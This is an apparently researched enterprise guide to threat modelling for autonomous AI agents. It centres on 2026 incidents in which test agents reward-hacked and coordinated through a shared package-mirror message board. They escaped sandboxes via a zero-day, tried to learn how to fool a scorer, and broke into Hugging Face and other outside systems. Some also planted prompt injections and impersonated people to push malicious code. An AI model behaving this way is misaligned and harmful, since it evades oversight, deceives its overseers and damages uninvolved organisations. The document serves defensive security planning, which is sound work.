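# Threat modelling for enterprises that deploy autonomous AI agents

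## Threat models, AI agents and the environments they run in

A threat model is a structured description of a system that sets out what is worth protecting in it, what could cause harm and what protects against that harm. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classes threat modelling as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence. A threat model can cover a piece of data, an application or a whole environment. Security teams do best to start threat modelling while the system is still being designed, and to revisit the model when the system changes.

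Assets are things of value. Sources of harm are anyone or anything that could damage them, deliberately or not. OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on software security, counts both a deliberate attack and a failed storage device as threats. A trust boundary is a line where parties with different privileges or responsibilities meet. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the body that sets web standards, recommends drawing these lines because threats often appear where something crosses them. Controls are safeguards that prevent, limit or reveal harm. In an accounts department, the bank balance is an asset, and the sources of harm include a fraudster with a forged invoice and a clerk who misreads a real one. There is a trust boundary where outside email enters the payment system, and requiring a second signature on large payments is a control.

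In 2020 fifteen practitioners got together to write a statement of principles for the field. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* boils the work down to four questions:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good enough job?

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, writes that the four questions organise most modern threat modelling. He is one of the fifteen, so he is not a neutral source, but OWASP and W3C also build on the framework. Security writers returned to it after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine applied the four questions to that intrusion and, under the second, added an AI agent that no human directed.

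A good threat model also lists its assumptions. OWASP recommends writing them down so that someone can challenge them later, and W3C advises asking what threat would appear if each one were false. A trust assumption here means something that the threat model takes to be true about an environment but that could be false. Threat models for AI agents contain many trust assumptions because much of an agent's history takes place on computers that the enterprise has never seen.

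### One contract renewal, handled three ways

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, wrote guidance on such systems with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies distinguish agents from ordinary generative AI, which produces text or images for a person to use, because agents have access to tools and permission to act with them.

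OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, illustrates the difference with an example. An enterprise needs someone or something to process its invoices. Partway through, a subscription to a document-signing service turns out to be about to lapse, and processing may stall without it.

An employee recognises the renewal as a new commitment and passes it to someone with authority to decide. Fixed software stops, because the renewal falls outside the rules its developers wrote. An agent may infer that the renewal supports the task and try to pay for it.

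In this example, the enterprise ends up with a contract that nobody with authority chose to sign, even though there is no attacker and nothing has to malfunction. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount may be under the limit. A threat model limited to intruders would miss this case. OpenAI recommends combining authority that covers only the current task with an approval step outside the agent's control. Routine invoices then go through, and the renewal goes to a person.

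The contrast is somewhat idealised, since real clerks sometimes renew things they shouldn't and real payment rules have gaps. But an agent has something like the clerk's latitude and works at the speed of software, so a bad inference can turn into a completed payment before anyone looks. The five governments' agencies, ASD's ACSC and its partners, set a stricter limit than OpenAI does, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can commit the company to a contract does not seem to fit that description. Deploying one anyway may be reasonable, but the enterprise should make a deliberate decision to depart from official advice.

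### What surrounds the model

The model only produces output. A harness is the software that connects it to its instructions, tools and execution environment. In the invoice case, the harness gives the invoice to the model, receives the model's request to call the payment system and passes that request on. OpenAI states that a harness provides no isolation by itself, though people often mistake it for a protective shell. Isolation depends on where the harness runs and on the controls around it.

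A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is calling, such as the invoice agent's token for the payment system. The token gives the agent access, but it doesn't establish that a particular payment is part of the agent's job. A large share of the controls for agents exist to keep access from being treated as proof that an action is part of the job.

A sandbox is an execution environment meant to isolate the code inside it from other systems. In its technical report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI describes a research service that gave each run its own container, a software compartment separate from its neighbours. Agents inside still had a command line and, depending on the workload, a browser or a way to install software packages.

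Egress is outbound network traffic from an environment and the routes it can take. A coding agent that downloads a package from a public registry creates egress. To avoid direct contact with public registries, OpenAI had its containers fetch packages from an internal mirror, a server that stores copies of public packages. Such a mirror is a shared service, a system that several isolated workloads may use. A mirror that can itself fetch from outside is part of the egress route, even though it looks internal on a network diagram.

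A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. OpenAI (2026) reports that in the July incident its models found one in the package mirror and used it to reach the open internet. A sandbox built exactly as designed can therefore still fail to contain an agent if the design relies on a component with an undiscovered flaw.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. OpenAI reports that during training, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the hidden original, copied it into its answer and received the reward.

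### One model, three environments

The model behind the invoice agent starts in a training environment, which consists of the data, tasks, reward signals and computers that a supplier uses to train a model. The model learns from a large body of text, and it also attempts tasks on real computers with real tools while the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. For agents, this practice on tasks is the part of training that matters most here. It means that agents act on systems long before any customer has one.

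The supplier runs this environment, and the enterprise sees only what the supplier chooses to publish about it. An enterprise that fine-tunes a model on its own data also has a small training environment of its own, which it can inspect fully. Enterprises have usually treated training as a manufacturing step that is over by the time they buy. This assumes both that the training computers stayed sealed and that nothing undesirable the model learned on them carried over into the product. The copied library gives a reason to doubt the second assumption, since the reward reinforced the copying.

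The evaluation environment consists of the computers, tasks and scoring software used to test the model. The supplier, an outside tester or the enterprise itself (during a pilot) may run the tests. The enterprise can inspect its own pilot closely, but for tests run elsewhere it generally gets scores and a written summary. The usual assumptions are that the test environment has no way out and that behaviour in the test predicts behaviour at work. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn against relying on the second assumption, because agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Training and evaluation can also share infrastructure, as they did at OpenAI, where the same container service hosted both kinds of run. A weakness in the shared infrastructure then affects both environments, even if the threat model shows them as separate.

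Laboratories deliberately run some of these tests with safeguards switched off. OpenAI's products have classifiers, programs that screen for high-risk cyber activity and block it. The company left them out when it ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and says it did so to estimate the model's maximum capability. A model that refuses every request to attack a practice machine scores zero, but that score doesn't measure what it could do for a person who got around the refusal. The laboratory needs the estimate of maximum capability to decide how strong the safeguards should be before release.

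That reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it means that the least restrained version of a model runs in the test environment, where isolation has to provide protection that classifiers would otherwise help provide. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how readily its models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this propensity can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt, the standing instructions that a supplier puts in front of every conversation. If the figure holds, it is good news for people who use ChatGPT. However, it is OpenAI's own measurement, and an enterprise that runs the model in a different harness under different instructions can't assume the same reduction.

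The last environment is the deployment environment, which consists of the systems, data, tools and credentials that an agent can reach while it does real work. The enterprise can see more here than in any other environment, and it has usually assumed that an agent with a valid credential and a sensible instruction will act sensibly. ASD's ACSC and its partners give a counterexample in which an agent follows a reasonable instruction to maximise a system's uptime by disabling security updates, because updates cause restarts. Enterprises also commonly assume that whatever an agent reads is only information. Prompt injection makes this assumption unsafe, because it places text in a document, web page or tool response that the agent treats as an instruction.

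### Who runs the agent

An enterprise's control over the deployment environment depends on who operates the agent. OpenAI distinguishes between enterprise-managed and platform-managed agents. Enterprise-managed agents run on infrastructure that the enterprise controls and call a supplier's model over the network. With platform-managed agents, a provider operates both the agent platform and the harness.

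| | Enterprise runs the agent | Platform runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model itself | Model provider | Provider |
| Harness and runtime | Enterprise | Platform operator |
| Isolation from other workloads | Enterprise | Platform operator, including isolation between customers |
| Credentials | Enterprise | Platform operator protects those it stores; enterprise limits what they open |
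| Who may use the agent, what it may reach, when it needs approval | Enterprise | Enterprise |

As the last row shows, customers keep some responsibility for security even when a salesperson says a managed service handles it for them. The platform operator can keep one customer's agent away from another's, but it can't know that a customer's invoice agent shouldn't renew contracts unless the customer says so and configures the limit. OpenAI also holds that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. Because OpenAI is a supplier describing the limits of its own duties, a buyer should check that account against the contract.

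Mixed arrangements are common. A harness may run on the provider's side and reach into the enterprise through a connector, which is software that the enterprise hosts to give the agent access to internal systems. The enterprise remains responsible for the connector even when every request through it starts elsewhere. In a platform arrangement, the enterprise mainly loses visibility. It may be unable to see parts of the infrastructure, and then has to ask the operator what evidence it can provide that its controls work.

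### Zero trust, extended to training and testing

Older network security relied on a strong perimeter and gave people broad access once they had logged in inside it. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published as NIST Special Publication 800-207, sets out the alternative. Under zero trust, an enterprise assumes that an attacker is already inside and trusts its own network no more than one it doesn't own. It must check who is making each request for a resource and whether that request is allowed, and it should grant no more access than the task needs.

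Rose and colleagues illustrate the problem with an airport. Everyone passes one checkpoint, and staff then treat them all as safe in the boarding area. Rose and colleagues call such a space an implicit trust zone and want it to be as small as possible, with checks moved closer to the resources they protect. An internal package mirror that accepts requests from every test run is also an implicit trust zone.

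Agents fit the scheme fairly easily, since Rose and colleagues already count applications and other non-human entities among those whose requests need checking. The 2020 publication does not extend the scheme to training and test environments, but extending it to an enterprise's own test systems is a short step. If neither ownership nor location is a reason to trust a system, then a pilot in the company's own sandbox needs the same checks as production as soon as it holds a working credential or shares a service with anything else.

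A supplier's environments are harder to control. Rose and colleagues concede that an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders, and no customer is going to install a checkpoint inside a laboratory's training cluster. But the customer can refuse to accept a statement about those environments in place of a check at its own boundary. Statements such as "the supplier trained this model in isolation" and "the model passed its safety tests" go into the threat model as trust assumptions, each with the evidence for it and the consequence if it is false. The controls around the deployed agent then have to hold even if an assumption is false. The same applies to traffic from a reputable laboratory's network, including at companies that have never bought anything from that laboratory.

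## The July 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing ran their own commands on the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. The agents had started in containers with no direct internet connection and got out through the internal package mirror, which agents had been probing since the spring.

There are three main accounts of the case. The first is OpenAI's own technical report. The second, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines how the agents reasoned and worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The third is from Hugging Face, the victim, which reconstructed the break-in. The accounts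 largely agree on what happened, but OpenAI and the outside investigators differ on why.

### What the design relied on

OpenAI controlled network access separately from each run's container, so an agent that took over its container would gain no extra network access. The rules varied by workload. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access or tools, while others could install packages or read web pages through a cache with centrally enforced rules. OpenAI wanted to stop uncontrolled outbound traffic, keep agents away from prohibited destinations and know which model had done what on the network.

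The mirror was Artifactory, a JFrog software product that OpenAI ran on its own infrastructure. It could fetch material from outside, and many workloads logged in to it with the same credential.

OpenAI does not list its trust assumptions as such, but the design depended on at least four:

- A run with no direct internet access has no internet access.
- Separate runs cannot communicate.
- A package mirror only delivers packages.
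- A shared credential is harmless if all it does is install packages.

All four were false by the end of June.

### May: notes in the mirror

On 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent kept trying and eventually attempted to make the mirror fetch outside material for it. This was an attempt at server-side request forgery, in which a caller gets a server to send a request that the caller could not send itself. The attempt failed, but along the way the agent wrote a file to the mirror. OpenAI has since traced the first such file to 20 April.

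Four days later another agent was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note in the mirror asking for it. By 13 May other agents had found notes like this, and over time they built a message board.

The agents could do this without breaking into anything, because the credential that OpenAI had issued for installing packages also let them write to the mirror, and separate runs could communicate through it. Wijk and colleagues found the same weakness in July, when the minimal permissions for installing packages were again enough to post messages. As they understand it, Artifactory's makers did not design it to keep its users from communicating. A threat model should therefore treat any service that one run can write to and another can read as a channel between them, whatever the service is for.

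On 26 May the request forgery worked. The containers still had no direct internet connection, but agents got online through the mirror, partly by using information from the message board. An internal team noticed at about this time, and OpenAI later conceded that it could have reacted sooner (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

The web cache had a similar weakness. It was meant to let agents read the web, but it also let them write to another company's platform. On the same day, agents with permitted access to the cache found six Hugging Face user tokens exposed on the public internet. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for further web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion.

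### Late June: the shared credential

The fourth assumption failed on 26 June, during a run of the ExploitGym hacking test. Agents found a flaw in how the mirror renewed access tokens and used it to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. They created administrator accounts and, over the following days, ran commands on the mirror.

One faulty check in the mirror was enough to remove the limits on the credential, which had seemed harmless because it carried few privileges. Every workload that held the credential had the same starting point for an attack. Sharing a credential also makes investigation harder, because the credential alone doesn't identify which agent used it.

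Heavy agent traffic brought the mirror down late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, built a fresh instance, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable paths. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July, and cyber tests resumed the next day. These were reasonable repairs to the faults that responders had found, but many test containers could still reach the mirror, and the mirror could still fetch from outside.

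### Back on the internet by 8 July

Agents reached a public bug-tracking page just after midnight UTC on 8 July. By that evening they had a new message board in the rebuilt mirror.

On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI reports that its outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then escaped by exploiting the mirror. A security test that covered only the rule against direct connections would have passed despite this other route.

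OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and some ran for several days. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

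The agents also divided up the work. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to others. To get results that would help the rest, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. An agent's findings therefore stayed available to the others after its run ended.

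On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found signing-key material that agents had left in the mirror days earlier and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI treats this as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face, but the weakness was the same, since the shared service retained material that the isolated containers were meant to keep separate.

The mirror could also have spread altered software. In activity that began on 9 July, an agent got the mirror to store the agent's own container image under the name of a trusted one. A workload that requested the trusted image could then have received the agent's code from a server that OpenAI had set up as the safe source. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the substitute.

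### Into Hugging Face

The agents first needed a base outside OpenAI. On 9 July they took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing provider, had left reachable without a login. Modal says its own platform and isolation held. The agents also stored data and attack material in an account at another provider, using a credential that was already exposed online.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Early the next morning an agent uploaded a dataset built to exploit Hugging Face's automatic processing, and a production server returned some of its own files, including credentials. That afternoon a second fault in the same processing system let agents run commands.

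According to OpenAI, its agents executed code on 41 production workers, which are computing processes that prepare datasets for display. Starting from a single worker, the agents gained administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they changed a private repository and opened a draft code change, but it never reached a release.

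Participation grew quickly once the attack showed results. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the share of active message-board agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, and that about 700 agents took part overall. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, some OpenAI agents objected to certain tasks on ethical grounds and others carried on in their place. Enterprises that rely on an agent to refuse a task need to consider whether another agent could do the same work.

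The attack had already slowed when Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Many of them, including the main coordinators, had stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. The outside investigators suspect that an external process killed the runs, but they do not know which one. The 41 workers and four repositories are therefore a poor guide to how far such an attack could go without interruption.

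### The part played by unsolvable tasks

In an ExploitGym task, an agent has to attack a practice program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Some tasks unintentionally specify a vulnerability that cannot be used to get the flag, and it is often hard to tell in advance which tasks these are.

OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. If that percentage counts each task once, agents were more than forty times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

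A task that no model has solved may be very hard rather than impossible. But Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that about 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. That is more than the 22% without a correct answer, so if both figures are right, agents solved some of the "impossible" tasks another way.

Running time probably explains part of the pattern. An agent that solves its task stops, while one with an impossible task can keep going until its budget runs out. OpenAI found that agents allowed to work for longer were more likely to probe the sandbox and join the board. The company had given some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products offer. It is hard to tell from these figures how much of the behaviour was due to the impossible tasks and how much to the extra running time.

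Either way, the agents were told that only the specified vulnerability would count, and they had no permitted way to succeed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among its explanations. The May incidents also began with missing files, and some of the research model's training had rewarded agents for getting around such obstacles in unintended ways.

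### Answers or the scorer

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. They inferred that Hugging Face might host material relevant to the tests and broke in to get it. OpenAI's later statement, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

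Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but think they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to find answer keys. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. They held back because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.

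The agents broke into another company to learn about such a check, but as far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI had not implemented one. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

The investigators' account is better supported by published evidence, since they read the agents' raw reasoning and quote it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, points out that OpenAI's report contains almost none of this reasoning. An agent that can already produce the answer also has little reason to steal it.

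But OpenAI's version has some basis. Agents did take challenge solutions from Hugging Face, and hundreds of agents are unlikely to have all had the same purpose. One of the main coordinators even hoped that Hugging Face's infrastructure was connected to the programs it had to attack, but dropped the idea after other agents found no connection.

The investigators' version is more worrying for a company deciding whether it could become a target. In that version, agents targeted Hugging Face because they guessed that it might hold clues to another company's scoring system, a risk Hugging Face could not have found by listing its own assets. If agents wanted only answer keys, a company that held none could feel fairly safe.

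### Limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice with more data. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which they believe together cover the great majority of the relevant activity.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to investigate, and OpenAI limited the period covered to 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, how much damage the agents did or whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate. They also did not check OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen before publication. Each report is therefore only a partial check on the other.

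OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. OpenAI also limited how much raw reasoning they could quote and commented on the report's emphasis and tone. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. Wijk and colleagues say that their wish not to discourage other laboratories from inviting investigators in affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

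The team could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in the time available, so it gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Those agents made errors that took time to catch, and the team cannot rule out that the agents misled it. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that the original agents had falsified in small experiments. These problems do not undermine the basic sequence of events, which OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's findings also support, but the more detailed claims about motive and coordination deserve more caution.

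### The view from Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected OpenAI to the attack. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system had driven the intrusion from start to finish, but not which model the system used. It considered that the model might have been a hosted one with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face reported the incident to the police.

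A threat model that assumes a criminal is behind every AI-driven attack would have led to the same two guesses. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack.

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It starts two days before the break-in because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. Hugging Face built it from logs that the agents had left in a code sandbox and compared them with its own platform records.

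The investigators at Hugging Face wanted AI models to help analyse the logs, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. It advises other companies to choose and vet such a model before they need it. Running the model on their own computers also keeps stolen credentials inside the company during an investigation.

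The published accounts of the damage differ. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents reached was ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. OpenAI's later report also mentions rows from private datasets and a large private file from a user's account, relating to a different security benchmark. The two companies may be counting differently, or the later investigation may have found more. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, according to Fortune (2026), so that timeline is not fully independent.

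### What ordinary enterprises share with the laboratory

Few companies deploy agents under the conditions of the July test, which ran tens of thousands of agents at once, assigned them to break into software, gave them days to do it and switched off the safeguards that would normally intervene. The main model was also a research prototype that no customer could buy. The July figures are therefore not a sound forecast for an enterprise that uses a commercial agent to process invoices.

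The weaknesses that the agents used are much more familiar:

| In the July case | In an ordinary enterprise |
|---|---|
| Package mirror that many isolated runs could reach | Internal mirror that serves developers, build servers and coding agents |
| One credential for many test workloads | Service account that many automated jobs use |
| Task with a missing file or no possible solution | Request with a missing attachment or a system that is down |
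| User tokens exposed on public sites | Tokens that employees or contractors have published by mistake |
| Automatic processing of uploaded datasets | Automatic processing of files from customers and suppliers |

Some security engineers conclude that the case has little to do with AI. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it a classic isolation failure because every isolated agent could reach a shared component with network access. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly recommends the traditional measures of isolating whatever executes code and giving machine identities minimal privileges and short-lived credentials.

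They are right about the remedies, but the threat has changed in at least one respect. Companies often accept the risk of an undiscovered flaw in an internal tool because finding one takes skill and patience, and few attackers will put that effort into a package server. In this case, the agents inside the environment repeatedly found such flaws in a commercial product. Willison (2026) notes that one set of Artifactory release notes lists eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

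An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, also reproduced the code execution on a Hugging Face worker after another agent had found the technique. It was running without production safeguards, which considerably reduce such behaviour by OpenAI's own measurements. Even so, an enterprise cannot assume that only an unreleased prototype is capable of this.

Hugging Face was in the position of an ordinary enterprise throughout. OpenAI was a customer of its platform, and Hugging Face was not running the test and had not deployed OpenAI's agents.

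## Attacks by other organisations' agents

Agents have also targeted organisations other than Hugging Face. In 2026, agents being tested at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and a British government institute all acted against outside organisations, although nobody had told them to attack those organisations. A threat model therefore needs an entry for outside agents that attack without human direction, alongside the usual entries for criminals and careless staff.

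### Tests with a live connection

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had ever reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations in total.

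In all six, the model had to retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym, this time by breaking into another machine in a fictional scenario. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with its test partner Irregular, which builds security tests for AI laboratories. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look.

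The most serious case involved four runs of the model Opus 4.7. Irregular had made up a company for the scenario, and the name matched a real website. When the agents had trouble reaching the fictional company, they found the real one online and broke in. They took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

An unreleased research model also failed to reach its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and got into one company's application through well-known weaknesses, including a debug page that displayed credentials.

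In the remaining case, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware. The agent obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its infrastructure, although it had no information about the company when it published the package.

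The Anthropic incident resulted from a misconfiguration that left an internet connection open, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment through a previously unknown flaw (a zero-day). A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* says that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape". The two faults need different fixes. Anthropic accepts that validating every internet path before the tests could have exposed the open connection, but such a check may well miss a zero-day.

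For the company being attacked, a misconfiguration is in one way more worrying than a breakout. Only a capable agent can break out, and it usually needs many attempts. An agent that someone has put online by mistake needs neither the capability nor the attempts, and any organisation that runs agents can make that mistake.

The open connection let the models get online, but it doesn't fully explain why they attacked the real systems they found there. In July Anthropic thought the models had reasonably mistaken those systems for part of the exercise, but it withdrew that view in an assessment that Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September. Anthropic now says that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to risk harm to complete the task.

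A company that an agent attacks by mistake can't count on the agent noticing its mistake. Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original runs and edited what they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs that its target was real became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped by itself in the original run once it concluded that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

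The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. This brought the total number of runs involved to seven. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### One scenario, several laboratories

Irregular also tests models for Meta and OpenAI. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on 7 August that models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. According to ComplexDiscovery, an Irregular spokesperson attributed the Meta case to the same environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

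Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the later disclosures all concern one underlying issue and should not count as separate incidents. It focuses on a scenario in which the fictional company's name matched a real, little-known domain. Irregular normally checks that fictional names don't belong to real businesses, but it missed this domain, and models from several customers then targeted it.

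Irregular has an interest in a low count, and its single scenario can't account for every incident, because Anthropic says each of its three July incidents came from a different scenario. But if Irregular is right about the name, the domain attracted agents from more than one laboratory by coincidence. Irregular also says that the site lacked several common security practices and that most leading models could easily exploit it.

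### Agents that were meant to be online

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the model providers' cyber classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this case from Anthropic's own misconfiguration because AISI gave its agents internet access deliberately.

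AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions where they expected other organisations' AI tools to read them. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on human vigilance.

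A faulty prompt led some of the agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because other agents behaved the same way even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

All of these agents were doing hacking exercises, but the intrusion into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, suggests that agents doing ordinary work can also pose a risk. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, OpenAI had given an internal agent a research question about spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

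Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried to get non-public data from another health agency and failed. It then found a flaw in the Medicare portal that let it run commands on the server without an account. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. The agent was running without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

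OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers called the impact relatively minor. The portal was an old system, separate from Medicare itself. It is worrying, though, that a refused request for statistics was enough to trigger the attack.

OpenAI's review also covers US government sites. AP's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that most of the activity reviewed so far was agents reading public web pages to answer routine questions. An unfamiliar agent in a company's web logs is therefore not proof of an attack. But Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that agents also used developer credentials they had found online to get public US Census data. Transluce, a research lab, found traces of an agent,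 apparently from OpenAI, making a crude and unsuccessful attempt to hack a Department of Education site.

### Who noticed, and when

| Case | When it happened | Who found it, and when | When those affected heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April 2026 | Anthropic, 24 July | From 27 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | Anthropic, August | By the September assessment |
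| AISI | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | GitHub before AISI's report of 4 August |
| Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI, 11 August | 10 September |

Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and neither had noticed anything. Australia's government had not noticed the Medicare intrusion either and will examine why in its investigation, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

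Attempts failed where people or software examined outside material before trusting it. The open-source maintainer rejected the suspicious code, and PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package, though only after 15 systems had run it.

Both OpenAI and the Australian government were slow to act on the Medicare intrusion. The government heard about it 84 days after it happened, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and about a month after OpenAI had discovered it. OpenAI emailed a mailbox for vulnerability tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability". Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

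Many companies have a mailbox for vulnerability reports, and the staff who sort it expect to hear from researchers who have found a flaw. It may now receive the first and only notice that an AI laboratory's agent has already exploited one. Whoever reads such a message should ask the sender whether its systems got in, when they did and what they took, and should pass the message to the incident team without waiting for anyone to reproduce the flaw.

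### Attacks with people in charge

People directed the agents in the espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which it described in November 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The operators picked about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack them. A few intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of decisions in each operation, such as whether to move from scouting to a break-in.

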